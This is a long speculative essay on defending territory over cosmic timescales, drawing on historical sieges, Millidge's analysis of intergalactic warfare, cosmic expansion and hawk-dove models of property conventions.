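A cluster also has a smaller border to guard than the same volume of scattered territory. A single sphere with the combined volume of 1,000 equal spheres is ten times as wide as each of them and has 100 times the surface area. Together, the 1,000 separate spheres therefore have ten times the border of the single sphere. The difference is greater on a flat map, where 1,000 equal discs have about 32 times the border of one disc with the same total area. In the invasion model, the force needed to close a border grows in proportion to the number of points along it, so the owner of the single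 sphere could close its border with a tenth of the force.

The deterrence threshold supports a more cautious conclusion. Suppose each of the 1,000 parcels is worth 1 to an attacker and θ is 10, so deterring an attack takes a defence equal to a tenth of the prize. If the parcels are scattered, each needs a defence of 0.1, for a total of 100. If they form a cluster and a single victory at the border wins them all, the prize is worth 1,000 and the defence must again be 100. By this measure, clustering doesn't reduce the defence needed unless the shorter border also raises θ.

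Clustering helps much more if the parcels can support one another. If an attacker can seize only one parcel at a time, and a shared reserve can reach any parcel before it falls, a reserve of 0.1 can deter attacks on all of them. If the attacker could strike fifty at once, the reserve would have to be 5, which is still far below 100. A group that clusters its territory therefore has good reason to keep strong barriers inside it, so that a breach in one place doesn't expose the rest.

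A cluster is also an easier target. A weapon that destroys everything within some radius might wipe out a cluster of 1,000 parcels in one attack, while destroying 1,000 scattered parcels would take 1,000 attacks. Suppose every attack has a 10 per cent chance of success. One attack on each scattered parcel would leave about 900 intact. One attack on the cluster would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving all 1,000 intact and a 10 per cent chance of destroying them all.

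The average is the same, so if the welfare group counts every flourishing life equally, it might not mind which it gets. But a religious group that wants its order to survive somewhere should strongly prefer to scatter, because the chance of losing all 1,000 independent parcels is practically zero. It would be willing to use more resources on defence to do so.

### Walls, water and mountains

The history of fortification fits the idea that technology changes the balance between attack and defence, though not always in the same direction. In the thousand years before 1453, no foreign army had broken through the land walls of Constantinople. That year an Ottoman army of perhaps 80,000, with very large cannon, took the city from about 7,000 defenders in 53 days. In 1495 the French used guns to take the Italian fortress of Monte San Giovanni in eight hours, although it had reportedly once withstood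 a siege of seven years.

Engineers responded to cannon with low, thick, angled walls that were harder to knock down. Malta had some fortifications of this kind in 1565, when its 6,000 to 9,000 defenders held out for nearly four months against an Ottoman force of 30,000 or more, until help arrived from Sicily.

The figures don't isolate the effect of the guns. Constantinople's 7,000 defenders had to hold about 20 kilometres of wall, roughly one person for every three metres, which was far too few to cover their border. With 30,000 defenders, the city might have survived the same cannon. Counting soldiers also leaves out the cost of the walls. The republic of Siena began a large programme of modern fortifications in 1553, had too little money left for an army, and surrendered in 1555. A high θ doesn't help a group that can't afford the fortifications needed to achieve it.

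The English Channel shows how much the same terrain can vary in defensive value. In 1066 about 7,000 Normans crossed it unopposed because the English fleet had gone home. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks with forces roughly equal in number to its opponents', but it couldn't cross the Channel, 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest, without control of the sea and air. In 1944 the Allies had that control and landed over 150,000 troops in Normandy in a day.

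Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their model with the 1940 and 1944 campaigns in France. In 1940 the German army went around the Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of France's eastern border, which France hadn't extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both sides had invested twice as much, France might have closed the gap. In 1944 the Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops thinly across many beaches. With far more troops on both sides, Germany might have defended every plausible beach well. These guesses are reasonable, but the model leaves out German skill and French mistakes, which also had much to do with the result in 1940.

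Mountains helped Switzerland in the Second World War, but it is hard to say how much. The country mobilised about 430,000 soldiers from a population of about four million. From 1940 it planned to retreat into the Alps if Germany invaded, abandoning the lowlands where most of its people lived. It also prepared to blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels, which were among the main things Germany would have wanted because they carried trade with Italy. German officers drafted plans for an invasion with between 11 and 21 divisions, but Hitler never ordered it.

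Switzerland seems to have raised θ and lowered V, the strategy recommended under the model, but it also bought Germany's gold, sold it arms and let its goods trains through, so Germany already had much of what an invasion could have won. Yugoslavia also had mountains, but in 1941 it spread its army along its whole frontier and surrendered in 11 days.

These cases suggest that terrain and fortifications can let a defender hold out against several times its own numbers, if it has enough troops to use them. None of the cases shows a hundredfold advantage, and none of the defences stayed as effective for long once attackers learned to deal with them. A group that wants to hold territory for a million years therefore can't assume that what protects it now will keep working.

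### Conquest, destruction and blackmail

The threshold V/θ applies to attackers who want to use what they take. An attacker may instead want to destroy the territory, perhaps because it hates the owner or fears what the owner will become. The relevant quantity is then how much the attacker would sacrifice to ruin the owner, rather than the value of the captured resources.

If θ is 10 and the territory is worth 100 to a conqueror, a defence of 10 is enough. But if another group would give 1,000 to see the owner destroyed, the same formula requires a defence of 100. Destruction is also usually easier than capture, because the attacker doesn't need to keep anything intact or station troops there afterwards. If this lowers θ to 2, the required defence rises to 500. Threatening to destroy the territory would be counterproductive, since that is what this attacker wants.

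The religious group that can't tolerate false worship anywhere might be an attacker of this kind, but real attackers often have several motives. The crusade against the Cathars was a war against heresy, but northern French lords also joined it to gain land. A defender who made its territory less profitable might have discouraged some of those lords without affecting the most zealous crusaders.

A threat to retaliate can deter an attacker that wants to destroy, if the attacker has something of its own to lose. Two groups that can each destroy the other may leave each other alone for a long time, even if neither could stop an attack. Deterrence does not require defence to have an advantage over attack, but the attacker must know who would retaliate and care about the result. Only physical protection works against a group that would accept its own ruin.

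Blackmail requires less than conquest or destruction, because the attacker may never have to fight. A group that values its territory much more than others do can protect it from conquest more easily, but is more exposed to blackmail. Suppose the welfare group's territory is worth 1,000 to it and only 10 to anyone else. If θ is 10, a defence of 1 is enough to make conquest unprofitable. But a rival with a one-in-five chance of destroying the territory could demand up to 200 for leaving it alone, twenty times what the territory is worth to the rival.

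The Viking raids on England show how payments to attackers can grow. The *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle* records that King Æthelred's government paid 10,000 pounds in 991, 16,000 in 994, 24,000 in 1002, 36,000 in 1007 and 48,000 in 1012. Historians doubt some of these figures, but the payments didn't bring lasting safety, and in 1016 the Danish prince Cnut became king of all England.

The victim of blackmail may doubt that the rival would carry out its threat, since an attack uses resources and gains nothing once the victim has refused. The rival can make the threat more believable by first destroying a small part of what it threatens, or by regularly attacking those who refuse. It doesn't need an army that could hold the territory, and strong borders don't help much if its weapons can pass over them. A group that is safe from conquest may therefore still have to devote a lot of resources to shelters,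 spare copies of whatever it values, and weapons that could reach the blackmailer.

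## Does distance in space protect an isolated cluster?

Distance weakens an army by lengthening its supply lines. But a projectile coasting through empty space needs no supplies, and launching it takes the same energy whether the target is one light-year away or a million. If distance protects an isolated cluster, it must do so in some other way.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, a neighbouring galaxy about 2.5 million light-years away. A single civilisation fills each galaxy and uses the energy of all its stars (a type III civilisation on the Kardashev scale). He assumes that the two are equally strong to within a factor of ten, that both have invented everything worth inventing, and that nothing travels faster than light. Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, concludes that an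 attacker would need far more matter and energy than a well-prepared defender, and would probably lose more than it could gain by settling whatever was left.

### Beams that arrive without warning

The attacker's first weapon is a huge array of lasers at each star, powered by solar panels around the star. The space between galaxies is so empty that it absorbs almost none of the light. The defender gets no warning, because no sign of the attack can arrive before the laser light does. Millidge suggests that all the arrays in a galaxy could fire at one spot a few hundred kilometres across, with a combined power of about 10^35 watts.

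Millidge calculates that this would deliver 10^32 joules, roughly the energy needed to blow the Earth apart, in ten microseconds. At 10^35 watts it would take a millisecond. Rob Wiblin repeats the error in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours presenting Millidge's argument. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the Milky Way's total output at 4×10^37 watts, which would deliver that energy in a few microseconds. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the Earth would be destroyed in either case.

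A second error concerns how tightly the attacker can focus the beam. Light spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the source. Millidge mentions sources thousands of kilometres wide. With light of one micrometre, a source 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot 29 million kilometres in radius at the distance of Andromeda. To shrink the radius to 300 kilometres, the source would have to be about 100 million kilometres wide.

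An anonymous critic noticed this problem in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, but asked for a source at least a thousand times wider than the formula requires. A swarm of panels orbiting a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be about 300 million kilometres across, which is wide enough. Synchronising its lasers would be extremely difficult, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

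A poorly focused beam would do nearly as much harm to a planet. If the 1,000-kilometre-wide source emitted the whole output of a star like the Sun, the Earth would receive about 110 times the intensity of normal sunlight. With the same focus, the whole galaxy's 10^35 watts would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about six hours.

The critic also objects that lasers scattered across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle, because signals between them take tens of thousands of years. This is true, but a surprise attack doesn't require such coordination. The attacker could fix the schedule long beforehand, and each star's array could aim separately.

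Distance protects the defender by making the attacker's information out of date. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit stars, along with any planets or panels around them, because stars move predictably. But a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second just after the attacker's last glimpse of it could be up to 17 light-years from where the attacker expected. If the attacker spread 10^35 watts over a disc of that radius to be sure of hitting the habitat, the beam would be about a thousandth as intense as sunlight at the Earth.

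Millidge's defender therefore keeps nothing important near a star. It divides the hydrogen from its stars among billions of habitats, each of which carries enough fuel for billions of years and changes course at random. The critic points out that these habitats would give off as much waste heat as a concentrated civilisation, so they wouldn't be hidden. But an attacker that could see exactly where a habitat had been 2.5 million years ago still wouldn't know where to aim.

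The critic has a stronger objection to Millidge's suggestion of using black holes as shields. Gravity bends light around a black hole and focuses it on the far side, so many places behind one would be more dangerous than open space. However, the plan doesn't depend on these shields.

### Projectiles that can steer

An attacker that wants to hit moving habitats needs a weapon that can search for them in flight. Millidge's second weapon is a solid object travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light (*c*). It needs no explosives because at 0.9*c* each kilogram carries about 1.2×10^17 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 28-megaton bomb releases. The projectile can survey the defender's galaxy as it approaches, choose a target and adjust its course until impact.

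A projectile travels more slowly than light, however, so the defender may see it coming. If launched from Andromeda at 0.9*c*, it arrives about 278,000 years after the light of its launch, which gives the defender slightly more warning than the 250,000 years Millidge and Wiblin both give. The projectile's speed matters much more. At 0.99*c* the warning shrinks to about 25,000 years, although the attacker needs nearly five times as much energy per kilogram.

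The defender gets the full warning only if it notices the launch. The attacker could hide the launch among its ordinary industrial activity and keep the projectile cold and dark during the flight. At 0.9*c*, the warning in years is a ninth of the projectile's distance in light-years when the defender first spots it, so a sighting 900 light-years away gives a century of warning. Millidge expects defenders to build networks of telescopes and outposts far beyond their own galaxies. They could also spread clouds of dust along likely routes, which would damage a projectile and make it glow.

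Once the defender has found a projectile, it can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A laser can blind the projectile's sensors and boil material off its surface. The escaping material pushes the projectile sideways, and a small push far enough away makes it miss. The critic objects that even a small push takes a lot of energy, and estimates that giving a million-tonne projectile a sideways speed of 25 metres per second takes 10^20 joules. That speed is enough to make it miss its target by 100 kilometres if the laser acts 4,000 seconds before impact.

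But accelerating a million tonnes to 0.9*c* takes about 10^26 joules, a million times as much. The critic's estimate gives the defender too much time. A projectile at 0.9*c* covers its last light-hour in 4,000 seconds, but light from the start of that stretch takes 3,600 seconds to reach the target. By the time the defender could see the projectile and hit it with a laser at the target, only about 210 seconds would remain, so the push would have to be 19 times stronger. The attacker would still use tens of thousands of times as much energy as the defender.

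This ratio applies to one projectile that the defender has already found, and an attacker would send a great many. Suppose the million-tonne projectile breaks into a billion one-kilogram pieces as it nears the target, and the defender's lasers can deal with 1,000 pieces a second, which is within the range Millidge thinks plausible. The lasers would need nearly 12 days to deal with all the pieces, so the defender must spot them more than 100 light-days away. The defender may run out of time long before it runs out of energy. Its advantage in the war as a whole is therefore probably much smaller than its advantage against one projectile, and nobody has estimated how much smaller.

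### Ships that have to stop

An attacker that wants to take territory instead of destroying it must send ships that can stop. This is hard for a rocket, because it must also slow down the fuel it has not yet burned. Wiblin's suggestion that the equipment for slowing down would weigh about as much as the equipment for speeding up therefore greatly understates the problem for rockets. A ship approaching at 0.9*c* with an engine that expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light needs about 2.5 million kilograms of fuel for every kilogram it brings to a halt. At 0.1*c*, the same ship needs less than 2 kilograms, but its slower approach gives the defender up to 22.5 million years of warning.

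The critic points out that a ship could brake without fuel with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between the stars. Millidge had considered this and answers that the drag would produce radiation the defender could see. Either kind of braking might take a fleet thousands of years, during which the defender could see it and attack it from anywhere in the galaxy.

Ships that survived would face an established civilisation with its industry close at hand, while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge thinks an invasion would make sense only late in a war, after bombardment had opened gaps in the defences. The invaders would then be small probes that copied themselves using wreckage from habitats and factories. If they built their own lasers, they could fire from hundreds or thousands of light-years away instead of millions.

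Infiltration is the most worrying of the three threats, because a single undetected probe could eventually grow into a rival civilisation. To prevent this, the defender must notice any unusual build-up of matter or energy anywhere in its galaxy. Millidge thinks this would be fairly easy in peacetime, but the defender would have to keep watching throughout a bombardment lasting millions of years.

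### Neighbouring stars are much less safe

Millidge's reasons for expecting defence to win depend mostly on distance, so they weaken as the combatants get closer. The table below shows by how much. The third column assumes that a habitat changes its speed by one kilometre per second as soon as the attacker has seen it.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when its beam arrives | How far the habitat may be from its expected position | Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9*c* |
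|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Neptune (4 light-hours) | 8 hours | 29,000 km | 27 minutes |
| Neighbouring stars (5 light-years) | 10 years | 316 million km | 7 months |
| Opposite sides of a galaxy (50,000 light-years) | 100,000 years | a third of a light-year | 5,600 years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | 5 million years | 17 light-years | 278,000 years |

The area an attacker has to search grows with the square of the delay, so it is about 250 billion times smaller between neighbouring stars than between the two galaxies. Projectiles are also harder to detect inside a galaxy, which has more dust and activity. Millidge thinks defenders still have a small advantage there, provided they live in scattered, moving habitats.

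A small defensive advantage would not be enough to protect the welfare group, whose thirty systems lie in the same region as the expanders' thirty. If an attacker had to spend 1.2 times as much as the defender to win, then by the earlier arithmetic the welfare group would have to spend five sixths of its income on defence to hold off expanders of equal wealth. It would do better to hold a cluster of systems on the far side of the galaxy, if it could get there first or trade for them.

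Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's history, when settlers from different civilisations arrive at about the same time, and peace once one of them has won. If he is right, a group is safest when it already has a galaxy to itself.

### Who would attack at such bad odds?

An attacker may have reasons to fight even if it expects to lose resources. Millidge argues that a machine that wanted only paperclips would leave neighbouring galaxies alone, because it could make more paperclips by staying at home than by spending its resources on a war. The same argument applies to any group that has something to make, but a group that only wants to expand, and has no empty galaxies left to settle, might bombard its neighbours for as long as it had any chance of taking a system from them.

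A group might also attack because it hated what its neighbour was doing. Wiblin replies that such a group could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating or trading, and that other civilisations would see the war and might intervene. Any help would probably take millions of years to arrive, so it would be more useful for deterring a patient attacker than for rescuing a victim.

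A stronger attacker has information just as old as an equal one's and gives the same warning. The critic therefore goes too far in complaining that Millidge built his conclusion into his assumptions by making the two sides equal, when most real opponents would be unequal. But strength still matters. If the Virgo cluster's roughly 1,000 galaxies united against one galaxy, that galaxy would probably fall with only a hundredfold defensive advantage, but might hold out with a ten-thousandfold one. One reply to Wiblin's presentation raises a similar case, in which a civilisation with a billion-year head start overwhelms its neighbour with numbers.

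### The price of living dispersed

Millidge's defence works only for a civilisation that has already dispersed, and humanity lives on one planet. Any hostile type III civilisation nearby could destroy humanity without warning. Millidge and Wiblin take some comfort that none has done so, although distant telescopes could have detected life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. This is some evidence that no such civilisation is close. The evidence may be weaker than it looks, because if an earlier attack had succeeded, we would not be here to discuss it.

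A young civilisation might not see its attackers spread towards it either. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to Earth when its first light arrives. At nearly the speed of light, it would arrive almost as soon as astronomers noticed it. It could even stay hidden until it arrived by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from there could no longer escape the region the civilisation would eventually settle. The delay would waste some starlight, which a patient civilisation might accept.

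Because a beam gives no warning, a civilisation has to stay dispersed all the time, even if nobody ever attacks. Dispersal takes fuel for changing course, and Millidge thinks it uses a star's hydrogen less efficiently than collecting the star's light. A large mind would also think very slowly if its parts were as far apart as the Sun and the Earth, because a signal takes eight minutes to travel that distance, compared with about three microseconds to cross a kilometre.

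How much a group loses by dispersing and staying mobile depends on what it values. The welfare group could probably fit flourishing lives into mobile habitats. A group that wanted to build one enormous mind would lose much of what it wanted, and the religious group couldn't move a holy planet at random without changing what made it holy. If dispersal halves what a group gets from its resources, the loss is equivalent to giving up half of those resources, however little of them it uses for lasers. The deterrence calculation leaves out this loss.

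A group could choose to concentrate anyway and accept the risk. Since beams can destroy anything on a predictable orbit, the most efficient structures may also be the hardest to defend.

### Persuasion, sabotage and unknown physics

In a footnote, Millidge sets aside espionage, hacking and attempts to change the enemy's beliefs. He expects hacking to favour defenders in the long run, because breaking good encryption takes far more effort than using it. He also assumes that each civilisation is unified and constantly corrects errors in its own thinking, so hostile ideas have little chance to spread.

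Encryption can't stop a recipient from being persuaded by a message. Such a message travels at the speed of light, needs no fuel to slow down and gives no warning. A civilisation couldn't protect itself from persuasion by scattering its habitats. If the same kind of mind ran all of them, an argument that changed one might change them all, just as one flaw could mislead every copy of a singleton's founders. The civilisation could refuse to read its rival's messages, but it would still have to study the rival's galaxy for signs of attack, and the rival would know it was looking.

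The other large omission is physics that nobody has discovered yet. People who replied to Wiblin's presentation suggested wormholes, which are hypothetical shortcuts through space. If a probe could carry one end of a wormhole into the defender's galaxy, the attacker could send reinforcements through at once. The defender might also use wormholes to move its own forces, so it isn't clear which side would gain. Another reply compared Millidge's weapons to early ideas of aircraft, which people expected to behave like boats in the sky.

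A more destructive possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if someone could push a small region into a lower one, the change might spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody would gain territory this way, but that might not deter a group that wanted to ruin or blackmail its neighbours.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written about whether good values can survive competition with groups that only expand, doubts that anyone can be confident about war in space. One reader who disagreed with him put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent. The same reader saw about a 40 per cent chance that advanced civilisations could trigger vacuum decay, but counted this separately because it would destroy territory rather than capture it. Both risks matter to a group trying to keep its territory,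 because it could lose that territory to either.

Millidge's arithmetical slips have little effect on the conclusion. Correcting the warning time helps the defender slightly, and correcting the focus of the beam means the attacker needs much larger equipment, so even the critic thinks that defence probably wins. The factors that the calculations leave out could affect the conclusion much more than these slips do.

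### Offence near the Earth

A group has to survive in one solar system before it can spread through a galaxy, and within a solar system most of the defender's advantages are missing. In an earlier essay, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), Millidge called planets a deathtrap because they are easy to see and can't move out of the way. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across, and he thought an independent settlement in space could fairly easily send a similar one towards the Earth. He concluded that expanding into space was almost the worst thing a nation on Earth could do for its own security.

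The defender's chances depend on how early it notices the asteroid. If we ignore orbital details, a push of two centimetres per second ten years before impact moves the asteroid by about the Earth's radius. A month before impact, the push has to be 120 times as strong. The attacker and defender need similar technology, so a defender that watches every large asteroid in the solar system might be reasonably safe from this weapon.

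Gwern Branwen's *Colder Wars* (2009) is more pessimistic. It argues that war in space would be less stable than the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, because an attack could come from many directions, fortifications wouldn't help, and the victim might be unable to strike back or even to tell who was responsible. A planet that had just lost its population to an unmarked asteroid would face both of these last two problems. But Millidge's scattered galaxy could retaliate, because much of it would survive the first attack, and a beam from Andromeda would leave little doubt about where it came from.

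Some military writers reach a similar conclusion about Earth orbit, arguing that the side that strikes first has the advantage. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz held that defence was the stronger form of war, partly because defenders fight close to their supplies, know where to hide and can prepare strong positions, while an advancing army wears itself out. These writers argue that none of this applies in orbit, because both sides are far from their bases, there is nowhere to hide or dig in, and an attack doesn't lose strength in the same way as it proceeds. A satellite is also a good example of Millidge's vulnerable target, since it follows a predictable path and carries little fuel for changing it.

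Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of small satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence. Destroying a few large satellites could cripple an army that depends on them, but destroying a few out of thousands would achieve much less. Such networks protect the satellites' service better than they protect orbit itself, because debris from the fighting could make orbit dangerous for everyone.

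Major Bradley Townsend (2018), in *Space*, points out that beliefs about the balance between attack and defence shape military doctrine, which determines what armed forces buy, and that these purchases then reinforce the beliefs. Commanders who think orbit favours attack may buy offensive weapons and so give their rivals good reason to strike first.

### When expansion closes the border

Distance might eventually protect a group of galaxies completely, because the universe is expanding. Gravity holds each group together, but the space between groups keeps growing, and the growth is currently speeding up. On the standard model, these distances will in the long run double about every 12 billion years. Eventually, even light leaving one group will never reach the next.

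Ord calculates that a signal sent now could reach about 20 billion galaxies, the farthest of them 16.5 billion light-years away (measured at their present distances). About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, so waiting a million years before setting out would forfeit only about 0.02 per cent of them. By the time the universe is about 150 billion years old, more than ten times its present age, only the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 53 smaller galaxies) will still be within reach.

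Other estimates differ somewhat. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* estimates that the Local Group will be isolated when the universe is 175 billion years old, and typical large clusters when it is about 120 billion years old. *The expanding universe* (2017) calculates that when the universe is 100 billion years old, anything now more than 92 million light-years away will be out of reach. On Ord's figures, the Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away, will go out of reach roughly 14 billion years after that.

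Slow attackers lose their chance much earlier. Ord estimates that craft limited to 2 per cent of the speed of light will be unable to leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years. Expansion also weakens attacks already on their way. If distances between groups grow tenfold while a projectile is coasting, one launched at 0.9*c* arrives at about 0.2*c*, with a sixtieth of its original kinetic energy. But a group may still be attacked after its neighbours go out of reach, because anything they launched shortly before then may still be travelling.

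Once the last attacks have arrived, no enemy outside the group can harm it. The group no longer needs to devote resources to defence, and its inhabitants can stop living dispersed unless they have enemies inside it. Even vacuum decay started elsewhere could never reach the group, because it spreads no faster than light. This is much stronger protection than attack merely requiring far more resources than defence, since it doesn't depend on the attacker's resources or motives.

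But expansion protects only whole groups of galaxies that gravity holds together. It will never separate the welfare group's thirty systems from those of the expanders if both lie in the Milky Way. Nor will it separate the two sides in Millidge's war. Andromeda is bound to the Milky Way, and Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, expect the two to merge, so the 2.5 million light-years between them would not give a civilisation lasting protection.

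The smallest cluster that expansion can make permanently safe is therefore one bound group of galaxies with no rival in it. A civilisation that starts in the Milky Way would have to take the whole Local Group or reach an agreement with everyone else in it. A civilisation that could travel farther might choose a larger home. Ord notes that the largest bound structures have a radius of about 10 million light-years, and that a civilisation might make a bigger one by gathering matter before expansion carries it out of reach. It could gather at most about 2 billion galaxies in one place, because it couldn't bring back anything from farther away. Moving that much matter would use up much of it, so the real limit must be lower.

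A group can also hold many of these safe regions, but it can't govern them as one territory after they separate. Before then, a civilisation could send hundreds of messages and replies between nearby groups of galaxies, which gives it time to settle how each region should develop. Afterwards, if one region abandons the shared values, the others will never find out, let alone intervene. The welfare group might accept this, since each region would keep producing flourishing lives for as long as its values lasted. The religious group would gain many independent chances for its order to survive, but its faith might eventually divide into thousands of faiths.

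All this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which they describe by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The standard model treats the density as constant, which means *w* is −1. Ord explains that groups still become isolated if *w* is between −1 and −1/3. Above −1/3, the expansion no longer accelerates and there is no limit to how far a civilisation, or its enemies, could travel. If *w* stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, so no cluster is safe.

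Recent observations have made the standard assumption that dark energy is constant less secure. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reviews results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps the positions of distant galaxies. Combined with other data, these results favour dark energy that changes over time, at a statistical significance of up to 4.2 sigma. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery, and the result depends heavily on which set of exploding stars the analysis includes. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025) finds only a mild to moderate preference for change, well short of ruling out the standard model. Even if dark energy is changing now, this doesn't show how it will behave over the next 100 billion years. A group relying on cosmic expansion to cut it off from others would have to maintain its defences until that happened.

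## Could property rights hold without a single ruler, and who would own what?

Cosmic expansion never separates neighbours within one galaxy, so the safety of the welfare group's thirty systems depends partly on whether the other two groups treat them as its property. Three things could make the other groups do so. An outside enforcer, such as a state, can punish anyone who takes another's property. The groups can follow a convention, a rule that each has reason to follow as long as the others do. Or an owner can rely on its own defences.

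An enforcer has to be stronger than any thief and close enough to arrive in time, but one able to protect everything may also be able to take it. A convention works without an enforcer, but only if everyone can tell who the owner is and an intruder does better by yielding than by fighting. An owner's defences work without anyone else's cooperation, but they use up resources for as long as the threat lasts, and a strong enough alliance can overwhelm them. Most property, such as a private house, relies on all three.

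### When does an intruder do better to yield?

The biologist John Maynard Smith explained how a convention could protect property without an enforcer. In his hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a prize such as a territory. An animal that plays hawk fights until it wins or gets injured. One that plays dove never fights, so it gives way to a hawk and shares the prize with another dove.

Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each averages −3. Two doves get 2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets nothing. Hawks do well while they are rare, but once they are common a dove does better, because getting nothing is better than losing 3. The mix is stable when hawks make up 40 per cent of the population, which is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury.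 A hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 per contest, and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

Maynard Smith then added a strategy he called "bourgeois", in which an animal fights if it is the owner and yields if it is the intruder. If every animal does this and is the owner half the time, each averages 2 per contest and nobody gets hurt. No other strategy can spread. A hawk in this population gets 4 as owner but −3 as intruder, for an average of 0.5. A dove averages 1, because it shares the prize as owner and gets nothing as intruder.

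The owner doesn't have to be stronger than the intruder for this to work. *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) summarises the result that any difference both animals can see could settle the contest. The opposite rule, under which owners always give way to intruders, is also stable in the game. *The Evolution of Property Rights* (Krier, 2008) reports the economist Robert Sugden's explanation that people settle on possession, rather than need or good looks, because it is obvious, hard to fake and can be judged without fine distinctions. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020), people played the hawk-dove game in a laboratory. Possession led them only to the rule that favours owners, and they coordinated best when the possessor had earned the prize.

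This kind of convention breaks down if ownership is unclear. In the example, if both sides believe they are the owner, both fight, and each averages −3. Once this happens in more than 16 per cent of contests, the animals do worse than they would in the mix of hawks and doves. Two probes that reached opposite sides of a star system in the same month might easily make this mistake.

### Very large prizes

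The convention also fails if the prize is too valuable. An intruder that yields gets nothing, while one that fights an equally strong owner gets, on average, half the difference between the value of the prize and the harm from an injury. If the prize rises from 4 to 12 and the harm stays at 10, an intruder gains 1 on average by fighting, so intruders fight. Everyone then averages 1 per contest, instead of the 6 they would average if they all kept to the convention.

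Good defences can make the convention last longer. If the owner wins nine fights out of ten, an intruder gains by fighting only if the prize is worth more than nine times what it would lose in a defeat.

A convention can protect a prize as large as a star system if those who break it stand to lose something equally large. If the expanders attacked the welfare group to gain one system, they would risk little if they could lose only a fleet, but far more if the attack exposed their own thirty systems to retaliation.

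Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, showed that respect for ownership can create attackers with little to lose. Where everyone respects ownership, a territory is worth more because its owner will keep it for a long time. An animal without a territory also loses less by fighting, because it has little hope of getting one by waiting. If territories last, animals can't breed without one, and vacant ones are rare, a landless animal loses almost nothing even by fighting to the death. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

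A fully settled galaxy would meet his conditions rather well. Star systems last for billions of years, none would be vacant, and most groups need some territory to achieve anything. The welfare group might then have more to fear from groups that own nothing than from the expanders. These could include heretics expelled by the religious group, or new minds created after every system had an owner. Such groups would probably be weak but have little reason to respect anyone's property.

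Grafen noted that a rule favouring the old over the young doesn't have this problem, because the young can expect to benefit later if they survive. By the same reasoning, landless groups would have a reason to keep the peace if they could expect to receive territory eventually.

Grafen's argument also weakens the evidence from animals. A speckled wood butterfly yields to one that already occupies a patch of sunlight on the forest floor, but these patches disappear within hours and new ones appear. Where territories last, Grafen thought owners win real fights because they are better fighters. Many intruders that seem to defer to an owner may only be checking whether the territory is vacant.

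Strangers may not share the convention. Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, retell Jared Diamond's example of the Moriori, who had lived on the Chatham Islands for centuries and traditionally settled disputes peacefully. In 1835, 900 Maori arrived from New Zealand. The 2,000 or so Moriori intended to offer to share their resources, but the Maori attacked first.

### How people have created property without a state

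Krier distinguishes two explanations of where property rights come from. People may design them together because the benefits justify setting them up, or they may converge on a rule without planning to, as the animals do in the hawk-dove game. Under the first explanation, people have more reason to establish property rights as a resource becomes more valuable, whereas under the second they have more reason to break the convention.

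The best-known example of design comes from the economist Harold Demsetz, who wrote in 1967 about the Montagnais people of Labrador. They had hunted beaver on land open to all of them. When European traders began buying furs in the early 1700s, hunting increased and beaver became scarcer. The Montagnais responded by dividing the land into family hunting territories. Demsetz concluded that property rights develop when a resource becomes valuable enough to make establishing them worthwhile.

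Critics have found several problems with this example. Krier says Demsetz misread the anthropological evidence about trespass. A hungry hunter could still kill every beaver in another family's lodge, as long as he ate them and didn't sell the fur. The new territories also didn't stop overhunting, and the Hudson's Bay Company, for a time the only buyer, took its own measures to conserve the beaver. The main theoretical objection is that Demsetz didn't explain who compared the costs and benefits or how everyone came to agree. If the hunters couldn't cooperate to limit their hunting, it is unclear why they could cooperate to divide the land.

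More valuable resources have also led to violence instead of property rights. Boyce and Bruner mention Nigeria, where the discovery of oil increased conflict. Bruner and Oxoby's *Investment under Anarchy* found in a two-player experiment that stronger property rights reduced conflict and increased investment, while a higher return on investment had almost no effect. This suggests that people need some security before a more valuable resource encourages them to invest.

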